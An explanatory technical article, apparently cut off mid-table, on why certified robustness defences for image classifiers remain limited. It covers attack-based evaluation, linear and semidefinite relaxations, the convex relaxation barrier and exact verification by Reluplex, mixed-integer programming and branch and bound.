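# Why provable defences against adversarial examples remain limited

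## What does a provable defence prove that a tested one does not?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual setting is image classification, where a program names what a picture contains. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to people. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that a change too small to see could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction. The weakness matters wherever someone gains from a wrong answer, as in malware detection or face recognition.

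A defence is a method meant to keep a model's answers correct under adversarial changes to its input. Researchers have tested most defences by attacking them and counting the failures. A provable, or certified, defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer.

### Measuring a small change

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one picture is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is much harder. Its common version has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks typically take each one as input in the form of about 150,000 numbers. MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, is the easiest of the three.

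The perturbation set contains every changed version of an input that the attacker may use. It usually consists of everything within a distance ε of the original, and that distance can be measured in different ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in whole steps, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of all the changes. With the common CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, an attacker could shift a single value by half the brightness range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each.

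The networks in question consist of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum through a simple function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival:

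margin(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

Here y is the correct class and f_j(x) is the score of class j. If a picture of a ship scores 4.1 for "ship" and 3.6 for "truck", its closest rival, the margin is 0.5 and the network classifies the picture correctly. A change that lowers the "ship" score by 0.3 and raises the "truck" score by 0.3 brings the margin to −0.1, so the network classifies the picture as a truck.

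### Defences that rest on tests

An attacker with full access to a network can compute how each pixel value affects the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. These sensitivities form the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel value once, by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead:

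x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The projection Π returns the picture to the perturbation set whenever a step takes it outside. The attack succeeds if the model mislabels the final picture. If it fails, either no adversarial example exists or following the gradient did not lead to one, and the attack alone does not show which.

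That ambiguity hid weaknesses in many published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless to attackers. Some first cleaned the picture with an operation that has no usable gradient. Because the cleaned picture resembles the original, the researchers ran the operation as normal to compute the model's answer, but treated it as doing nothing when they computed the gradient. Other defences added randomness, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. When tested on their own, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy.

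Better testing did not end the cycle. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose creators had already tested them against tailored attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether AI agents can write such attacks unaided, counts more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In its final version, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the benchmark's real-world defences. Models have improved a great deal since, so it is unwise for a defence to rely on a shortage of skilled attackers.

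Croce and Hein (2020) tried to set a minimum standard for testing defences in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their method, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts a success if any one of them works. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradient. For 49 models from recent papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported in all but one case, and more than ten percentage points lower in 13 cases.

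One CIFAR-10 network in that collection shows how easily a test can overstate robustness. Its scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss came out as zero for almost every pixel value. The network kept 79.67% accuracy under an automatic version of PGD, but only 40.22% under the full ensemble. Croce and Hein found that dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's answers, made the PGD test far more accurate.

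Adversarial training has stood up better. The two defences in the 2018 group that did not depend on useless gradients were both forms of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and S is the set of allowed changes. In practice, PGD attacks each batch of training pictures, and the network then learns from the attacked pictures under their correct labels. If the inner maximum were exact, a sufficiently low loss would itself be a guarantee. But PGD gives only the worst picture it finds, so the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

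Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the bound was close. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up well. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. AutoAttack later lowered the reported accuracy under attack of one of their published models from 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop compared with those of some other defences it tested. Still, each accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the network, and can only fall as attacks improve.

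### What a proof has to establish

A classifier f is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

A proof is difficult because it must cover every allowed change to the picture. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists. Checking the cases one at a time is infeasible because, even if each pixel value can change only in whole steps and by at most eight, a CIFAR-10 picture can have up to 17 to the power 3,072 versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

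The definition also covers only stability. If a network is confidently wrong about a picture, a certificate for that picture guarantees that the network stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood, as Brau and colleagues stress. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test picture only if the network classifies it correctly and a proof covers its whole perturbation set.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network is robust at a given input. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe its task as finding the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set. If that minimum is positive, the network chooses the correct class throughout the set and is robust there. Suppose the true minimum is 0.2. An attack can only find pictures with margins at or above that, such as 0.4. A fast verifier computes a lower bound, a value that the margin never drops below. A lower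 bound of 0.1 proves robustness, but a lower bound of −0.3 does not prove it, even though the network is robust at that input.

A verifier is sound if it never calls an input robust when it is not. A complete verifier is a sound one that, given enough time, always either proves robustness or produces an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", as it did with the −0.3 bound. Some writers define completeness separately from soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that a complete verifier return "true" for every robust input. An ordinary attack that returns "true" whenever its search finds nothing is complete in this sense, but it is unsound because it can miss adversarial examples. The broken defences had seemed robust because the attacks used to test them missed adversarial examples in this way.

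The condition "given enough time" matters because real verifiers run under a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system in which a proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the submitted counterexample and check the output. A claim of robustness can't be checked so quickly, which helps explain why a wrong answer is penalised so much more heavily than a failure to answer.

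### Three accuracies

Every comparison between tested and provable defences rests on one inequality:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and at which it is robust. Usually, nobody can compute it directly. The left-hand inequality holds because a sound verifier certifies only pictures that are truly robust, and it may miss some. The right-hand inequality holds because an attack succeeds only by finding an adversarial example, and truly robust pictures have none. Pictures whose adversarial examples go undetected also survive the attacks. Both inequalities require the same network, test pictures and perturbation set.

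In a hypothetical test on 100 pictures, a network misclassifies 10 before any attack, and the strongest available attack succeeds on 30 more. The network still classifies the other 60 correctly under attack, so its empirical robust accuracy is 60%. A verifier proves robustness for 40 of those 60 and returns "unknown" for the other 20.

| Pictures | Outcome | Truly robust and correct? |
|---|---|---|
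| 10 | Wrong without any attack | No |
| 30 | Attack succeeds | No |
| 20 | Attack fails, verifier returns "unknown" | Undecided |
| 40 | Verifier proves robustness | Yes |

Certified accuracy is 40%, and true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 60%. If a better attack breaks 5 of the undecided pictures, the upper bound drops to 55%. If a tighter verifier then proves another 8, the lower bound rises to 48%, and 7 pictures remain undecided. A complete verifier with unlimited time would make the two bounds equal. No future attack within the perturbation set can succeed on the 40 proved pictures, and testing cannot guarantee that for any picture.

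The gap between the proved lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound found by attack can be narrow. For one MNIST network trained to be easy to verify, Croce and Hein report a proved robust accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and 93.96% under AutoAttack. The true value lies between these figures, which are 0.64 percentage points apart. For networks with adversarial training alone, the gap is often wide, and much of it is due to the verifier. According to Li and colleagues, complete verification can certify high robustness for small networks trained this way, while most incomplete methods cannot.

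The inequality orders three numbers for one network. It does not compare a network built for provability with another built only to withstand attacks, and that comparison matters more to anyone choosing a defence.

Provable defences are limited in three ways. First, an exact proof that settles every undecided image requires a search that can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Second, training a network to suit a fast verifier usually makes it less accurate. Third, the proof holds however long the attacker searches, but only if the attacker stays within the perturbation set.

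## How can one bound a network's output for every input in a region at once?

A verifier can't run a network on every image in a perturbation set because there are too many, but it can calculate a range for each number inside the network that holds for all those images. Incomplete verifiers do this with a relaxation, a simpler description of the network that includes all its possible behaviours and some impossible ones. The lowest margin in the relaxation can't be higher than the network's lowest margin, so it is a valid lower bound, but an impossible behaviour can make it negative even when the network is robust.

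A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main relaxations work. Suppose its margin is

f(x, y) = 2.5 − ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y)

and the attacker can choose any x and y between −1 and 1. (Here y is the second input, not the correct class.) If both ReLUs receive positive numbers, their outputs add up to 2x, which is at most 2. If only one does, its output is also at most 2. The lowest margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the network is robust. A real network has far too many such cases to check by hand, so a fast verifier tries to reach the same conclusion without them.

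### Intervals

Interval bound propagation calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W and adds constants b. If the inputs lie between l and u, the weighted sums lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Multiplying an input by a positive weight gives the smallest result when the input is smallest, while multiplying by a negative weight does so when the input is largest. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

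In the example, x + y and x − y both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the margin stays positive. The margin could only fall that low if x + y and x − y both equalled 2, which would require x = 2, a value outside the region. Interval arithmetic misses this because it ignores that both expressions depend on the same x and y.

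Computing interval bounds takes the same order of time as running the network normally. For a network with d layers of w neurons, where a neuron is one weighted sum together with its ReLU, Li and colleagues list the time as proportional to d·w², because each layer needs only four multiplications of a matrix by a column of numbers. Interval bounds can therefore handle ImageNet networks, but there they are too loose to certify anything. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), they are still the most successful choice for training a network to be verifiable.

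### Triangles and straight lines

A tighter relaxation keeps each ReLU's output tied to its input. Suppose the input z lies between L and U. If L is positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if U is negative, it always outputs zero. In either case the verifier can describe the neuron exactly. The neuron is unstable if L is negative and U is positive, and the triangle relaxation then allows any output that satisfies

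ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z and ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

On a graph these three lines enclose a triangle, and the true function runs along its two lower sides. In the example L is −2 and U is 2, so the upper line is (z + 2)/2. Putting that line in place of both ReLUs gives

f(x, y) ≥ 2.5 − (x + y + 2)/2 − (x − y + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x

The y terms cancel, which they could not do with intervals. The right-hand side is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.5. This improves the bound by 1, but the bound is still too loose to prove a statement that is true.

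The remaining error arises because the relaxation treats the two ReLUs as independent. The upper line meets the true function only at z = −2 and z = 2. When x + y is at either of these ends, x − y is 0, where the line is too high by 1. The two lines are therefore never both exact for the same input, but the relaxation doesn't account for this.

In a larger network, finding the lowest margin that satisfies all the triangle inequalities is a linear program, the problem of minimising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Solvers take polynomial time but are slow in practice. The tightest version needs two extra linear programs for every neuron, one to find L and one to find U. Li and colleagues put the time for a single picture on a typical CIFAR-10 network at several hours to several days.

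CROWN, a method from 2018, and its relatives avoid the linear program. They replace the triangle's two lower sides with a single line αz, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the verifier can choose separately for each neuron. The verifier then works backwards from the output. It starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs, and substitutes the lower line for every output with a positive weight and the upper line for every output with a negative one. This leaves a weighted sum of the numbers entering those ReLUs, which the verifier can rewrite in terms of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats the substitution until only the pixels remain:

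margin ≥ A·x + c for every x in the perturbation set

Here x stands for the whole picture, A for one coefficient per pixel value and c for a constant. With an ℓ∞ radius of ε around the original picture x₀, the lowest value of the right-hand side is

A·x₀ + c − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …)

The example needs only one round of substitution, which gives 0.5 − x and therefore a bound of −0.5, the same as the linear program's. In deeper networks, the single lower line usually makes the bound somewhat looser than the linear program's.

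The verifier needs a neuron's L and U before it can draw that neuron's lines, so it has to repeat the backward calculation for every neuron in every layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, 2019) conclude that the time grows with the square of the depth, but Li and colleagues list it as d·w³, which is linear in depth. Quadratic growth is correct if the verifier traces every range back to the pixels. Either way, the calculation is practical for networks with around 100,000 neurons.

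### Semidefinite relaxations

A semidefinite relaxation also describes how neurons vary together. It relies on the fact that a number r equals ReLU(z) exactly when

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0

The last condition forces r to be either 0 or z. It contains the products r² and rz, which a linear program cannot include, so the verifier treats each product as a new variable. The verifier lists the number 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs in a column vector v. The matrix M = vvᵀ contains every product of two entries of v, and each condition above is linear in the entries of M.

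Requiring M to have the form vvᵀ would make the problem as hard as the original, so the verifier requires only that M be positive semidefinite, meaning that kᵀMk ≥ 0 for every column of numbers k. Every matrix vvᵀ has this property, because kᵀvvᵀk is the square of k·v. Some matrices that correspond to no real input also have it, and these are the relaxation's false behaviours.

This is enough to settle the example. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two ReLU outputs, s their sum and t their difference. Adding r₁² = r₁(x + y) to r₂² = r₂(x − y) gives

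(s² + t²)/2 = xs + yt

In a positive semidefinite matrix, the entry for xs is at most the square root of the entry for x² times the entry for s². The same holds for yt, and the entries for x² and y² are at most 1. It follows that (S − 1)² + (T − 1)² ≤ 2, where S and T are the square roots of the entries for s² and t². So S is at most 1 + √2, about 2.414. The sum of the two outputs cannot exceed S, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2.414 = 0.086. This bound is well below the true margin of 0.5, but it is positive, so it proves the network robust.

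The matrix has a row and a column for every input and every neuron, so its number of entries grows with the square of the network's size. Solving time is polynomial in depth and width, but Li and colleagues report that a network with about a thousand neurons takes from several hours to a day, even with a specialised solver. The extra computation does not always give a better bound. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when each layer has only one neuron.

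### How errors build up with depth

Small errors matter because the ranges in each layer depend on those in the layer before. Suppose the two ReLUs in the example feed a further neuron:

ReLU( ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) − 2 )

The two outputs never add up to more than 2, so this neuron always outputs 0 and should need no relaxation. But the triangle bound allows a sum of up to 3, so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable, with an input between −2 and 1 and an output of up to 1. If the next layer multiplies that output by 10, the error grows from 1 to 10.

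Each layer can add errors in this way and magnify those from earlier layers. According to Li and colleagues, the accumulated error prevents linear relaxations from certifying any meaningful robustness in networks with more than ten layers.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many fast verifiers of this type, each a little tighter than the last. Salman and colleagues studied how much tighter they could get, and showed that they all fit one framework, in which each ReLU has its own convex relaxation. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, which makes it easy to search for a minimum. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the true function of a single ReLU, so no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than the linear program that combines the triangles with the tightest ranges L and U. This limit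 also applies to methods that solve the dual problem, a companion problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the original.

They then measured this limit by solving linear programs for every neuron of their test networks, about 100 million programs in all. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with PGD attacks, a fast linear method by Wong and Kolter, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The table converts their error rates into accuracies for three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

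| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by exact solver | Certified by best triangle bound | Certified by fast linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| On linear bounds | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

For the adversarially trained network, the extra computation raised certified accuracy by about 10 percentage points over the fast method. The exact solver certified another 27 points, even though it ran out of time on some pictures. The additional pictures it certified are robust, so the attack missed no adversarial examples for them, and the triangles were too weak to certify them. The gap almost disappears for the network trained on linear bounds, which suits this type of verifier.

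A second experiment measured the largest radius each method could certify on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times. The samples are small, and the real gaps could be narrower because PGD may overestimate the radius at which adversarial examples first appear.

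The results are also consistent with errors accumulating with depth. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the best triangle bound certified an average radius of 0.044, while PGD found adversarial examples at an average radius of 0.081. With nine hidden layers of the same width, the radii were 0.025 and 0.095, and the ratio of the PGD radius to the certified radius rose from 1.9 to 3.7. For networks trained on linear bounds, the ratio was about 1.4 at both depths.

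### Constraints that link neurons

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately, as a function of the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also relaxes one neuron at a time, but as a function of all the inputs that make up z. In the example, x is at most 1, so ReLU(x + y) ≤ 1 + y and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding these shows that the two outputs total at most 2, which gives the exact minimum margin of 0.5. The triangle's upper line for ReLU(x + y) is the average of two tighter bounds, 1 + x and 1 + y.

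Li and colleagues explain that the tightest relaxation of this type can require exponentially many inequalities, so a practical verifier has to search for the few that matter. The paper's fast algorithm uses such a search, and it certified more than the best possible method within the barrier.

Other verifiers relax several neurons together. One of these, k-ReLU, takes small groups of unstable neurons and finds the smallest convex set that contains their joint behaviour. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that for groups of three, this set's volume was seven to nine orders of magnitude smaller than that of the set from DeepPoly, a close relative of CROWN. The number of perturbation sets certified on one test network rose much less, from 316 with another single-neuron method to 506 with k-ReLU. Much of the volume that k-ReLU removed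 evidently did not affect the lowest margin.

In theory, considering neurons together can give tighter bounds than considering them one at a time. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) discusses networks that output the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. The output can never exceed 1, but for a simple network that computes this function, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that considers the ReLU together with the other numbers in its layer gives exactly 1. Earlier work had proved that single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function.

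Li and colleagues describe multi-neuron methods as the tightest of the linear relaxations and the least scalable. Their running time ranges from d·w³ to exponential in the number of neurons, depending on how many constraints the verifier keeps. With good rules for choosing constraints, they have still handled CIFAR-10 networks of about 100,000 neurons faster than exact methods.

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every true behaviour of the network satisfies and some false behaviours violate. In the example, ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) ≤ 2 is a cutting plane. Adding it to the two triangles removes every false behaviour with a margin below 0.5. Verifiers based on linear programs could always use such inequalities, but the much faster CROWN-style methods could not. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the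 first of these fast methods that can use any cutting plane.

GCP-CROWN takes its cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose program for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any valid inequality keeps the bound sound, so GCP-CROWN can use the solver's cutting planes even if the solver doesn't finish the problem. Running the solver still takes time, though, and good cutting planes can be hard to find. In the two-ReLU example, proving that the sum never exceeds 2 amounts to solving the original problem.

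*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) obtains constraints with less computation by reusing the linear bounds that linear propagation already produces at every layer. It uses these bounds to discard parts of the input region that don't need further checking. This tightens the ranges for the remaining region, which helps verifiers that split the problem into cases.

### Running cheap verifiers first

A sound verifier's proof is valid even if the verifier is loose and fails on most other pictures. So once a fast verifier has certified a picture, there is no reason to run a slower one. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle by running a fast linear verifier on each picture and a semidefinite one only if the linear one fails. The cascade certifies every picture that at least one of its verifiers can certify, so in principle it does at least as well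 as the best of them.

They tested it on two MNIST networks, each with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. One network had been trained with a semidefinite bound and the other with linear bounds.

| | Trained with a semidefinite bound | Trained with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by linear verifier alone | 42% | 82% |
| Certified by semidefinite verifier alone | 88% | 88% |
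| Certified by cascade | 88% | 88% |
| Minutes per picture, semidefinite verifier alone | 329 | 329 |
| Minutes per picture, cascade | 191 | 59 |
| Minutes per picture, fastest version of cascade | 111 | 35 |

The basic cascade cut the running time by 42% for one network and 82% for the other. These figures match the shares of pictures that the linear verifier certified, because its own running time is negligible. The reduction therefore depends on how many pictures the linear verifier can certify for a given network. The fastest version also simplifies the semidefinite stage by starting with a few constraints, adding more only if the bound is still inconclusive, and skipping constraints that rarely help. This raised the reductions to 66% and 89.5%.

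In a harder test on the network trained with a semidefinite bound, the linear verifier certified 14% of pictures, the semidefinite verifier 22%, and the cascade 36%. Although the semidefinite relaxation is tighter, its solver failed to converge on some pictures that the linear verifier could prove robust.

The time savings are large mainly because the baseline was so slow. Even the fastest version needs 35 minutes per image on a small network for the easiest of the standard datasets. Li and colleagues say that linear relaxations, and even complete verifiers, can finish within minutes on networks of around a thousand neurons. Many complete verifiers also first try a bound that is quick to compute, and search further only if it is inconclusive.

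### A limit for all convex relaxations

Each improved relaxation gets past some failures of the last, but Mao and colleagues proved that no relaxation that handles the network one layer at a time can give exact bounds for every network. This holds even if the relaxation considers all the neurons in a layer together.

Their proof starts from a small network. Its first layer turns two inputs between −1 and 1 into two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the rest of the network computes

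|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

The first layer can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. The output would be 0 at (1, 1), but its true minimum over the points the layer can produce is 1. Any convex relaxation of the first layer contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it must also contain (1, 1), and the lower bound it gives can't exceed 0. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes the error arbitrarily large.

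Relaxing several layers together still gives inexact bounds for some networks. Mao and colleagues construct such a network for any fixed fraction of the layers short of the whole network. They insert extra layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until the two parts that must be considered together are too far apart for the relaxation to link them. Only a relaxation of the entire network is exact for every network, and computing it is as hard as the original verification problem. A practical verifier can instead get exact bounds by dividing the input region into pieces small enough for the relaxation to be exact on each.

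## Why does an exact answer require a discrete search?

A ReLU is on when it passes its input through unchanged and off when it outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes every ReLU as on or off, only weighted sums remain, so the margin becomes a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Finding its lowest value over the images that produce those settings is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly in polynomial time. The two-ReLU example, with the margin 2.5 − ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y) and both inputs between −1 and 1, has four on/off patterns:

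| ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x − y) | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| On | Off | 2.5 − x − y | 0.5 |
| Off | On | 2.5 − x + y | 0.5 |
| On | On | 2.5 − 2x | 0.5 |

The smallest of these values, 0.5, is the exact minimum. A method that moves gradually through the inputs can miss it. At x = −0.5 and y = 0, both ReLUs are off and the margin is flat, so the gradient doesn't show that the margin is lower elsewhere. To guarantee the exact minimum, a verifier has to account for every pattern.

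Exact verification is a discrete search in the sense that each ReLU is either active or inactive, even though the pixel values vary continuously. With k ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units. For k = 100, that is more than 10³⁰.

Many ReLUs add no patterns to the search. If a neuron's input range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable, meaning that it stays on, or stays off, for every image in the perturbation set. Only unstable neurons count towards k. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports that an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs in an MNIST network were unstable at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. With 121 unstable neurons, there are up to 2¹²¹ patterns, or about 10³⁶, yet the paper's verifier examined an average of two cases per image. Li and colleagues list an exponential worst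 case for every family of complete verifier, so in practice verifiers differ in how many patterns they can rule out at once.

### Reluplex

A satisfiability-modulo-theories solver decides whether any values satisfy a list of conditions that mixes logical choices with arithmetic. In robustness verification, the conditions describe the network, the perturbation set around an input and a margin of zero or less. Any values that satisfy them all give an adversarial example (or an exact tie). If no such values exist, the network is robust at that input.

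The simplest way to use such a solver is to split every ReLU into its on and off cases, which can produce 2ⁿ linear problems for n ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found this practical only for very small networks. Their solver, Reluplex, splits as late as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and stores each ReLU's input z and output r as separate variables that may temporarily violate r = max(0, z). It first repairs any broken linear condition, then looks for a ReLU that violates this equation and changes z or r to satisfy it. Such a repair can break something else, and the process could go on forever, so Reluplex splits a ReLU after repairing it five times.

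Their paper gives the example of checking whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for an input between 0 and 1, can output at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. It raises the output to 0.5, which means that ReLU(x) must output 0.5 as well. The input to that ReLU is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5. Now x must be 0.5, so the other ReLU receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every condition now holds, so the solver has its answer without splitting.

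Reluplex also tightens the ranges of its variables, which can show whether a ReLU is on or off without splitting it. This is enough to solve the two-ReLU example. A margin of zero or less requires the two outputs to add up to at least 2.5. Neither can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5, and both ReLUs must be on. But then their sum is 2x, which is at most 2, so no adversarial example exists.

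Larger networks do need splits, but often far fewer than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested prototype networks with 300 ReLUs each, built for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once the solver had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter ranges often settled the rest. Proving one safety property for 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, compared with up to 10⁹⁰ patterns in each. The solver ran out of time on four other networks.

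### Mixed-integer programming

A verifier can also write the network as a mixed-integer program, in which a whole-number variable stands for each on/off choice. To encode r = ReLU(z) for an unstable neuron whose input lies between L and U, the verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ U·a and r ≤ z − L(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third inequality forces r to 0, so the neuron is off. If a = 1, the fourth becomes r ≤ z, which together with r ≥ z gives r = z, so the neuron is on. With this encoding for every unstable neuron, the program describes the network exactly, and a general-purpose solver can minimise the margin.

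The solver begins by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. For a given z, U·a rises with a while z − L(1 − a) falls, so r can be largest where they are equal, at a = (z − L)/(U − L). Substituting this value gives

r ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

which is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The solver therefore starts from the same linear program as an incomplete verifier. If the result is inconclusive, it sets one of the variables to 0 and then to 1, and solves both of the resulting programs.

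Any valid values of L and U lead to the same final answer, but they strongly affect how long it takes to reach. In the example, the true range of each ReLU's input is −2 to 2, which gives a relaxed bound of −0.5 on the margin. Using a range of −10 to 10 for both inputs would lower the bound to −8.5. Tight ranges can also show that a neuron is stable, in which case it needs no whole-number variable.

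Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on their network with 4,804 ReLUs. Their full method solved an average of 1.9 linear programs per image. When they calculated the ranges over all valid images instead of just the perturbation set, the average rose to 650. In a separate test, they replaced L and U with −M and M, where M is the larger of −L and U, as several earlier verifiers had done. This raised the average to 1,279 because widening a neuron's range raises its upper line. For a neuron with a range of −0.1 to 2, the line is too high by about 0.1 at z = 0, but with a range of −2 to 2 it is too high by 1.

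Tight ranges take time to compute, so their verifier starts with interval arithmetic and then uses linear programs only for neurons that could still be either on or off. Once a range shows that a neuron is stable, a tighter one would not improve the encoding.

### Branch and bound

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) explains that both methods are forms of branch and bound. The verifier starts with the whole perturbation set as a single case and calculates a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, it closes the case. Otherwise it splits the case in two, with an unstable neuron on in one and off in the other. That neuron is now linear in each case and needs no relaxation. The split may also narrow the ranges of other neurons. During the search, the verifier also tests individual inputs and stops if one has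 a negative margin.

Reluplex uses the same kind of split but a looser relaxation, with r ≤ U in place of the triangle's sloping upper line. It searches for an adversarial example through its repairs.

In the two-ReLU example, with the triangle's upper line for any ReLU that is still unstable, the search runs as follows:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
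| All inputs | 0.5 − x | −0.5 | Split on x + y |
| x + y ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x − y)/2 | 0.5 | Closed |
| x + y ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x − 0.5y | −0.5 | Split on x − y |
| x + y ≥ 0 and x − y ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x − y | 0.5 | Closed |
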